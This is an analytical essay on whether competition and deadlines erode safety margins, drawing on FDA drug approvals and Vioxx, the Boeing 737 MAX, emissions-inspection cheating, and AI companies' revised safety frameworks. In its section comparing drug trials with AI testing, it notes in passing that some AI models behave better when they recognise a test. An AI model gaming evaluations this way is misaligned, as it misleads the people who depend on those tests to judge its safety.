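Restrictions on access may have mattered more to customers abroad. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 a few days after the US government's order cut off Fable 5, and told potential customers that a few rules shouldn't be able to take frontier AI away from them. George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, told Gordon that the order had "really backfired" because governments could no longer count on access to American models. Neither a competitor's advertising nor a consultant's opinion shows how many customers left.

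#### How much use has moved

Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in one week in July. That figure probably overstates their commercial success. If the Chinese models had cost $4.40 per million tokens and all the others had cost $50, the price of Fable, 57% of tokens would have been about 10% of spending. Their actual share of spending was probably higher, because many American models cost less than Fable. OpenRouter's customers are also mainly developers, so they may not be typical.

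Spending can understate adoption too. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they downloaded. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. It estimated that replacing one of them would take six months but said it could abandon most of the others almost immediately. It could therefore drop most of them quickly if it came to see them as dangerous.

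Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, predicts that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb's behaviour only partly supports this, since running the models on US servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Using Qwen to summarise a support call also doesn't help anyone launch a cyberattack, so we can't infer much from this choice about how Airbnb weighs harm to strangers.

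Some customers couldn't consider the safety of the underlying model because they didn't know which model it was. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. The House chairmen want suppliers to list the AI models inside their products, which would help buyers avoid a model they distrust.

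### How to measure demand for safer AI

To learn how safeguards affect demand, a researcher needs a case in which the safeguards change but price and performance don't. Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier comes close. It reached Claude's own apps and developer platform before the versions sold through Amazon and Google. If biologists' use rose by, say, 20% on Claude's own services during that gap and by only 5% on the others, the old safeguard was probably holding back a good deal of demand. Comparing biologists with lawyers on each service would help rule out other causes, such as an advertising campaign.

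That would measure how much customers dislike false refusals, but not what they would pay for safety. To measure that, a researcher could offer businesses several versions of a model at different prices. One version might delete customers' files less often, and another might be harder for criminals to use against strangers. If businesses paid 10% more for the first and nothing extra for the second, they would be paying to protect themselves but not others, much as buyers of heavy vehicles did.

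## Whether faster drug approval saves or costs lives

Customers who dislike an AI model's safeguards can usually switch to another model. American patients seldom have that choice with a new medicine, because companies can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Approval requirements delay useful drugs as well as harmful ones, and economists call the delay in patients' access to useful drugs the drug lag. People may die from taking a drug the FDA approved too early, or while waiting for one it approved too late. Sixty years of changes to American drug rules give some evidence about which mistake does more harm.

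### The 1962 law

In the late 1950s, the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard News Office (2008). Reviews slowed as the agency added checks after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug worked. Before then, they only had to show that it was safe.

In a 1973 study of this law, Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. He predicted 41 a year, but only 16 a year appeared (Mulligan, 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). The number of new drugs in the United States also fell by 54% relative to the number in Britain, so the decline probably wasn't just a worldwide shortage of discoveries.

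Congress wanted to keep useless drugs off the market, so a decline in new drugs could have meant that the law was working. Peltzman therefore looked for signs that the missing drugs had been useless. If the law had screened out useless drugs, the new drugs that remained should have kept their sales better as doctors gained experience with them, but they didn't. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective even had a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. Peltzman concluded that the law hurt consumers, on balance, about as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

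The fall in new drugs is much better established than this estimate of its cost. Sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works, because many illnesses pass without treatment and patients may credit a useless pill for their recovery. No one knows which diseases the 25 missing drugs a year would have treated.

### Deadlines for reviewers

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about which drugs it rejected. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, or PDUFA. Drug companies pay the FDA a fee for each application, and in return the agency promises to decide 90% of applications on time. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) gives the original deadlines as 12 months for a standard review and 6 months for a "priority" drug, one that is much better than existing treatments or has no satisfactory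 alternative. Congress cut the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997.

If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its reviewers. Critics worried from the start that the agency would become too dependent on the companies it regulated.

In a 2008 study, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker tested whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. In their original figures, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

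The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five of the black box warnings" but said the FDA's own records had errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. In the corrected version, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

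That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap this wide would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on very few cases. If four of the 13 did not belong, the rates would be about 10% and 5%, and chance could plausibly explain the gap.

#### The longer study and the reply to it

Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with a different team, including Chattopadhyay. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* first checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of approvals, using a sample of 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress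 moved the deadline. It is hard to explain these patterns by anything other than the deadlines.

Carpenter and colleagues compared the safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each treated, how novel it was and how much experience its maker had. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high. They suspect that deadlines do the most harm to the final stage of review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks.

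Another possible explanation is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early, so the doubtful ones are still waiting when the deadline approaches. Those drugs would have more problems later even if nobody had hurried. To test this, the researchers also compared these drugs with ones that had spent a similar time in review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and got similar results. That makes the explanation less likely, although the FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings over the years.

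In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 study contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added these explanations, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli wasn't neutral, since he had defended the FDA in 2008 as one of its economists, but that doesn't make his corrections wrong. However, severe safety problems are rare, so a study of a few hundred drugs could easily miss a real effect. The reply therefore weakens Carpenter's result without showing that the deadlines were harmless.

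Even if Carpenter is right, it doesn't follow that the FDA should go back to slow reviews. PDUFA also paid for more reviewers, and extra staff can speed up a review without making it less careful. In the 2008 study, as Psychiatric Times quotes it, Carpenter and his co-authors recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", which they thought would keep reviews as efficient without adding to the danger.

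Ending the drug lag may have made new medicines riskier for Americans. When medicines reached patients in other countries first, American reviewers could learn from side effects there. US reviews are now among the fastest in the world, so Americans often get the benefits of a new drug first and are also the first to discover its dangers. The economist Mary Olson, who has studied this change, is among those who argue that faster decisions have sacrificed some safety.

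### How one drug can change the result

Carpenter's studies give a drug that a few thousand people took the same weight as one that millions took. To find out whether faster approval helped patients overall, researchers have to estimate how much people gained and lost.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to weigh the benefits of faster approval against its harms. They estimated that the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), by bringing drugs to market sooner, was worth $7–11 billion to drug companies and $7–20 billion to consumers, a total of $14–31 billion. They converted this total into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They compared that with an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. To calculate this bound, they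 assumed that PDUFA caused every withdrawal and that none of the withdrawn drugs helped anyone.

The figure for life-years gained equals the dollar total divided by $100,000. Because that total includes company profits, the figure doesn't measure how much longer patients lived. The real health benefit could be smaller, or larger if the drugs were worth much more to patients than their sales revenue.

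#### Vioxx

A bigger problem is that the estimate of the harm relies on reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA when they suspect a side effect. For some kinds of drug, 94% of side effects go unreported, and the FDA warns against using these reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

The problem matters most for Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Going by the reports, Vioxx killed 1,349 people. But heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one would often have had no reason to suspect a painkiller. Officials seldom get blamed for victims whose heart attacks were never linked to the drug.

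A 2024 recalculation replaced the reports with estimates from a study led by the FDA scientist David Graham. Graham's team compared members of a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with members who took similar painkillers, and applied the difference to all Vioxx prescriptions nationwide. They estimated that the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks. If 44% were fatal, Vioxx killed 38,720 to 61,600 people, at least 28 times the number derived from the reports.

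Philipson and colleagues had assumed that each of these deaths cost 16.2 years of life. In the lower case, the loss is therefore

38,720 deaths × 16.2 years = 627,264 life-years,

which is twice the highest estimate of what PDUFA gained.

PDUFA's harms and benefits are closer when measured in money, because the recalculation gives less weight to years of life further in the future. At $100,000 per life-year and a 9% annual discount rate, the lower death toll costs $32 billion, for a net loss of $1 billion against PDUFA's highest estimated benefit of $31 billion. With the higher death toll, $300,000 per life-year and a 3% discount rate, the cost is $232 billion and the net loss is $201 billion. If PDUFA's benefit was only $14 billion, the net losses would be $18 billion and $218 billion.

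#### How much of the harm PDUFA caused

The recalculation attributes every death from Vioxx to PDUFA, with the caveat that the FDA might have approved the drug anyway. If PDUFA was responsible for a quarter of the harm, its share of the cost would be $8–58 billion and its benefit $14–31 billion, so either could be larger. If it was responsible for a tenth, its share would be $3–23 billion, and the act would probably have done more good than harm.

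It isn't clear how many lives a slower review of Vioxx would have saved. If reviewers had used the extra time to find the danger, they could have prevented nearly all the deaths. If they had approved the drug a year later without finding the danger, patients would have avoided one year of exposure. But researchers discover some side effects only after many people have taken a drug, so they might also have discovered the danger a year later. In that case, the delay would have saved very few people.

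The death toll is disputed too. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that these were "not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model. Any estimate needs a model, because no test can show which heart attacks a drug caused. But the figure extrapolates from one health plan to the whole country, and the recalculation leaves out the benefit of Vioxx's pain relief. Neither study's total is settled, though the reported deaths are clearly a worse guide.

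#### Averages and rare failures

Suppose faster approval gains patients 3,000 life-years per drug, but one drug in a hundred has a hidden flaw that loses them 600,000. The average loss is 6,000 life-years per drug, so faster approval does more harm than good. Yet a researcher who studied 50 of these drugs would have a 61% chance (0.99^50) of finding no flawed ones, and would then conclude that faster approval had only benefits.

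A study that starts from a known disaster can err in the other direction. The Vioxx figures show how much harm one failure can do, but not how often faster approval would lead to another. The result depends on that frequency more than on almost anything else, and a few decades of drug approvals are too short a record to measure it well.

### When delay costs the most

In a pandemic, a delay can cause more deaths than Vioxx did. Mulligan estimates the effect of COVID-19 vaccines arriving six months later in the United States. With 500,000 deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, the delay would have caused 500,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 225,000 more deaths, nearly four times the higher estimate for Vioxx. Mulligan values each life at $2.1 million, a fairly low figure because many of the people who died were old or already ill, for a total of about $0.47 trillion.

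This leaves out what people give up to avoid infection while they wait. Mulligan's second method includes lost work and other disrupted activities, which raises the estimated cost of the delay to between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, depending mainly on how much economic activity the vaccine would have restored.

People who can't get a vaccine also turn to substitutes that the FDA doesn't control and nobody has to test. Schools closed, for example, and one adult in five skipped or postponed medical care for a serious problem. A strict rule for one product can therefore push people towards alternatives with fewer checks, as AI safeguards did with Hugging Face.

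Mulligan's figures include the losses from delay but not the losses from approving a bad vaccine. Enormous numbers of healthy people take vaccines, so even a rare side effect could harm many of them. Mulligan acknowledges that a mistake could also damage the FDA's reputation, which might make people trust its later decisions less.

The case for speed is also strong for generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Patients have already used the original for years, so a long review protects them mainly against poor manufacturing. In 2015, the median approval time for a generic was 42 months. The FDA found that a generic cost 6% less than the brand when it was the only one on sale and 48% less when there were two. Slow approval of the second copy costs patients a lot of money and probably gives them little extra safety.

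### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025, the FDA announced the *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, which aims to review selected drugs much faster, in one to two months. The agency promises to keep its usual standards of safety and effectiveness. A drug can qualify because it meets an urgent medical need, but also because its maker offers a lower price or moves production to the United States. The last two reasons have little to do with how much patients would suffer from a delay.

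Many FDA staff were alarmed by the agency's new expedited drug programme. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) reports that some reviewers of Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill heard that they could skip certain regulatory steps. The FDA normally takes up to 60 days to check that an application is complete, but it agreed to do this in two weeks. Two senior officials declined to sign off on approvals under the programme because they doubted its legality.

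Reviewers could still delay decisions. In January 2026, Reuters reported that they had done so for two of the drugs because of concerns about safety or effectiveness, including the death of a patient taking one of them. Two outside experts found the delays reassuring.

Speeding up one review can also slow others. Janet Woodcock, a former senior FDA official, said the vouchers probably penalise "all other applications" before the agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. This risk was greater because a fifth of the staff at the FDA's drug centre had left within a year. If a voucher brings one drug forward by eight months and delays ten equally useful ones by a month each, patients lose more than they gain.

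Buyers may provide a second check on drugs that are approved quickly. Bloomberg Government's *FDA's Plan to Speed Drug Reviews Risks Skepticism From Insurers* (2025) warned that insurers, which have long distrusted fast evaluations, might not pay for such drugs. A company that wanted coverage would then have a reason to produce better evidence than the FDA had time to examine.

*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Reuters reported that month that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department denies this, but the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May.

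It is too early to say whether the faster reviews were safe. The first approval came in December 2025, and safety problems can take years to lead to a withdrawal. Vioxx was on sale for about five years before Merck withdrew it. It is also unclear whether the most urgent drugs needed a new route. One of the 12 drugs, a treatment for advanced pancreatic cancer, took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do under the FDA's existing rules.

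### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Drug reviewers have evidence that AI companies mostly lack. Before a drug goes on sale, its maker compares patients who take it with patients who don't, so reviewers can spend extra months studying real results. Developers test AI models too, but no trial covers everything millions of users will ask a model to do, and some models behave better when they recognise a test. A proposed waiting period for new AI models would therefore help only if someone used the time to learn about the danger or prepare for it.

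The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and a manufacturer can stop selling one that turns out to be dangerous. American AI companies don't need a comparable licence to release a model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Releasing an open-weight model too early is therefore harder to reverse than approving a drug too early, which strengthens the case for caution with these models.

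Most of the harm from a bad drug falls on the people who take it. The patients who took Vioxx also got its pain relief, and the deaths stopped accumulating after Merck withdrew it. Much of the harm that people fear from AI would fall on people other than its users, and the worst of it would continue after a company stopped selling its product. Even the higher Vioxx estimate may therefore understate the harm that a single mistaken approval of an AI system could do.

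## Where competition cut safety margins in aviation and vehicle inspection

Aircraft makers and car inspection stations do much of the safety testing in their industries. Unlike the FDA, which has no rival that could approve a drug first, they can lose business to competitors. Their records help show whether competition itself reduces safety, and which parts of a company's work suffer when it does.

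### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 jet with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was planning an entirely new aircraft, and in January the head of its commercial division told employees he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, called Boeing to say the airline was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An analyst estimated that developing it would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

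The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can lead to a stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

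Investigators found that MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

#### Avoiding simulator training

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, because simulator time is expensive for airlines. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million.

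This goal affected both the aircraft's design and what Boeing said about it. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". That year managers also turned down an engineer's request for a computer-based check on the airspeed reading, partly because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

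In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Later that year the FAA provisionally accepted a computer course that it expected to take about two hours.

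#### Cuts that airlines couldn't see

Boeing also saved on testing, cutting 2,000 hours in 2012 from the repeat tests that check whether changes to an aircraft's electronics have broken anything. That November, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents but had no record of giving them to the FAA, which it wasn't required to do.

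A cockpit alert should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It was standard equipment, but a software error meant that it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing noticed in August 2017, planned to fix the alert in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the Lion Air crash. Nothing suggests that competition caused the software error, but Boeing chose to delay the fix and not to disclose the problem. The FAA later said that its safety rules hadn't required the alert.

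An airline choosing between Airbus and Boeing could compare fuel use, price and training time, but it couldn't check Boeing's test hours or internal test results. The cuts fell mostly on testing, training and disclosure, as we would expect if competition erodes the safety measures that buyers can't check.

Buyers were also partly responsible. Southwest had negotiated a contract that penalised Boeing if pilots needed more training. But some foreign airlines asked about simulator sessions in 2017, and Boeing's chief technical pilot talked one airline out of using them. That airline was apparently willing to pay for more safety than Boeing wanted to provide, and it decided against the sessions without knowing about MCAS.

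#### What the cuts cost Boeing

Investors hardly reacted to the first crash. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before it to $440 in March 2019, nine days before the second. The FAA was also slow to react. In December 2018 it estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on March 13.

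By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. If avoiding simulator training saved it $400 million, the saving justified the financial risk only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 2 percentage points (0.4 ÷ 19). This calculation leaves out the extra sales that the training promise may have won and the harm the crashes did to other people, but the cuts still look like a poor financial risk even for shareholders.

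The people who made the decisions faced different incentives. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2016, two years before the first crash, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, stock options after the first flight for keeping to the schedule, and that September it gave an award to the pilots who had developed the short training course. Teal could see how much time each decision would save, but he told the House committee that when he approved the MCAS redesign, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it.

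Airlines have since returned to Boeing. The company took 165 orders in October 2026, its best October since 1997, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026). Of these, 150 were for the MAX, though one customer, Avolon, accounted for 140. No customer cancelled an order that month. Southwest was about to receive the first MAX 7, the smallest version, after a long certification process (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*).

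The orders may mean that airlines trust the repaired aircraft. After the crashes, Boeing planned to make MCAS use both sensors and to stop it from activating repeatedly, and it recommended simulator training after all. But an airline that wants a large fleet of such jets has only one other major supplier. This weakens the threat of permanently losing customers, which Klein and Leffler's argument depends on.

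#### How much to blame on competition

The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, doesn't attribute everything to competition from Airbus. Employees told the committee that Boeing had begun to put schedules and costs ahead of engineering after it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. After the 787 Dreamliner had battery fires in 2013, federal investigators found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight in that program too. Boeing wasn't short of money either. One study found that it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

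The crashes also had other causes. The day before the Lion Air crash, a third pilot in the cockpit of the same aircraft told the crew to cut power to the tail motor, and they regained control. The captain didn't record this for the next crew.

Even so, the evidence that competition reduced safety margins is unusually direct, and most cases of suspected corner-cutting leave no comparable record. The telephone call from American Airlines explains why Boeing kept the old airframe, and the Southwest contract and internal emails link specific omissions to one selling point.

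### Airline profits and deregulation

One aircraft is too little evidence of how competition usually affects safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents. The link was strongest among smaller airlines. This fits the earlier point that a company in urgent need of money has less reason to protect its future reputation. But low profits aren't always a sign of strong competition, since a recession or high fuel prices can also cause them.

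BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. One explanation is that managers who are close to a target trim safety spending to reach it, perhaps without noticing. If Madsen is right, an airline whose profits suddenly collapse should become safer, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Rose's result.

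Deregulation tests the effect of competition more directly. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air fares, so airlines competed on service instead. Once they could compete on price, many passengers thought service got worse, and people feared that less visible qualities such as safety would decline too, as Rose explains in a separate paper. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes several alarmed commentators, including a *Washington Post* columnist who wrote in 1987 that flying was riskier than ever.

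US accident rates kept falling after airlines were deregulated in 1978. That rules out a large deterioration in safety but not a small one, because better aircraft and equipment were making flying safer anyway. If those improvements alone would have halved the accident rate and it fell by only 40%, competition would have done real harm even though the rate fell. Deregulation freed fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in force. The experience therefore suggests that price competition can be compatible with safety where a regulator sets a minimum and the worst failures make headlines, but we can't infer from it what airlines would have done without the rules.

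### Testers who depend on the people they test

The FAA leaves much of the checking of Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees, who act as the FAA's authorised representatives. They know the aircraft better than an outsider would, but Boeing pays their salaries. At least four of them knew about the test pilot's 10-second response, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

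Car inspection has the same weakness, but there it is easier to measure. New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and dealers to test vehicle emissions. The car's owner chooses the station, pays it and wants a pass. The people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the transaction. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station can't attract customers by charging less.

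An inspection station has good reason to please car owners. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. The test fee is small, but many stations also do repairs, so losing a customer can mean losing that business too. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such revenue as gross profit. Failing a car may bring in some immediate repair work, but the owner can take the car to another station for the retest.

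A mechanic can cheat fairly easily by erasing the fault codes in the car's computer. The car must then be driven for a while before the computer finishes repeating its checks. New York let cars from model years 1996–2000 pass with two checks incomplete, but newer cars with no more than one, so an older car was more likely to pass before its computer had found the fault again.

#### The effect of a nearby rival

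Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each one, about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates, allowing for the area and each car's make, model, age and mileage.

Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that roughly one in 80 would-be failures passed. The first rival had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising with each added rival up to about the fifth.

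The effect varied with how easily a station could cheat and how easily it could lose the customer:

| | Change in pass rate for each extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |

The contrast between older and newer cars is the best evidence that stations were cheating, since honest differences between neighbourhoods should have affected both. This evidence is imperfect because older cars fail more often, which gives stations more chances to be lenient. The result for luxury cars is also consistent with cheating, because their owners were less likely to switch stations when there were others nearby.

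Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations lead the "race to the bottom", but their figures support this only where stations have many rivals nearby. With no rival nearby, a new station's pass rate was 0.96 points lower than an established one's. Each rival narrowed that gap by 0.22 points, so new stations became more lenient than established ones only when there were more than four rivals, and the average station had 1.6.

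Another check uses stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. Nearby rivals shouldn't affect these stations. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals, which supports the theory, but they fell by about 0.8 points for each additional rival. Something besides competition evidently differs between areas with many stations and areas with few. The researchers say they can't be sure that competition caused the leniency.

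#### Competition or the payment itself

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York suggested that stations fraudulently pass 20–50% of the cars that should fail. If those rates held here, stations wrongly passed about 0.5 to 2 million cars, and nearby competition accounts for only 2–8% of them.

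That share is probably too low, because owners will drive more than two blocks for a lenient test and the earlier research covered an older kind of test that was easier to rig. But the gap is so wide that most of the cheating probably comes from letting owners choose and pay the tester, and nearby rivals probably make it somewhat worse.

The remedy depends on which of these matters more. Having fewer stations would solve only the smaller part of the problem. If the state assigned each car to a station and barred that station from repairing it, passing a faulty car would no longer win the station any business. A stricter test can also help, as the newer cars show. The outside assessors who now work inside some AI companies raise the same question of who chooses them and who can end the arrangement.

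### When rivals make a company less careful

Competition seems to have reduced safety where safety conflicted with what customers wanted. Car owners wanted their cars to pass inspection, and Southwest wanted short pilot training. Inspection stations and Boeing went along for fear of losing their business. The harm fell mainly on passengers and anyone who breathed the exhaust, rather than on the customers. Airlines had their own reasons to avoid a crash, but Boeing had kept them from learning how likely one was.

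Competition had little or no effect on inspections of luxury cars, whose owners were unlikely to take their business elsewhere, or of newer cars, for which the rules made cheating difficult. Airlines after 1978 had a regulator, and their passengers would hear about any crash.

Having few competitors does little to protect safety margins. Boeing had one main rival, and in New York's vehicle inspection market the first rival mattered more than any later one. Pressure can also come from deadlines, which may have had a similar effect on the FDA's drug reviewers. A company under pressure that wants to keep its safety margin would do well to look first at the work outsiders can't inspect, because a manager short of time can cut it without losing a sale.

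## Whether AI companies keep their safety commitments under competition

AI companies, like Boeing, do much of their safety work where customers can't see it. They test models, watch for misbehaviour during training and decide which models their own staff may use. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and protections a model needs before further training or release. These frameworks are largely promises, and each company can rewrite its own.

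OpenAI did so in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026, and both new versions refer to competitors. We would expect this if competition erodes safety. But in August and September 2026, OpenAI announced two pauses in important parts of its training, then cancelled the release of a new model because of how it behaved in tests.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, need adequate safeguards before release. Models at the Critical level, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also need safeguards during development.

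Under the same update, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The clause is reasonable in that once attackers can use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm but still inconvenience honest customers. However, small changes could add up. If OpenAI and its rivals made ten adjustments that each raised the total risk by 1%, the total would rise by about 10%, although no single change had looked meaningful. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, on the advice of an internal safety group. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause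 as soon as it appeared. The changes OpenAI announced in August 2026 made its requirements stricter.

The 2025 update also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI had previously required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, and Fortune reports that these became voluntary. OpenAI explained that it had decided to track only dangers that met five criteria, such as being measurable and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and to handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It didn't mention competitors. Still, disinformation mostly harms people other than the customer, so we would expect a company under competitive pressure to drop this kind of protection first.

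### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required a set of protections for each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, drops the company's earlier promise to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would no longer be bound to stop scaling or delay a release, even if a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures. The policy now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap for safety work and rules for regular risk reports and outside review. It also includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

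Anthropic (2026) presented version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. It was more direct with Business Insider, saying the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The Wall Street Journal also blamed competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called that explanation oversimplified but not wrong, and wrote that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

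Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the clearest case of competition weakening an AI company's safety promise, because Anthropic named competition as a cause. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's models became less safe. Such a promise requires nothing of a company until its protections fall behind its models, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it then, when the pressure to break it would have been greatest. In the months after dropping the promise, Anthropic still restricted one model and slowed some of its training.

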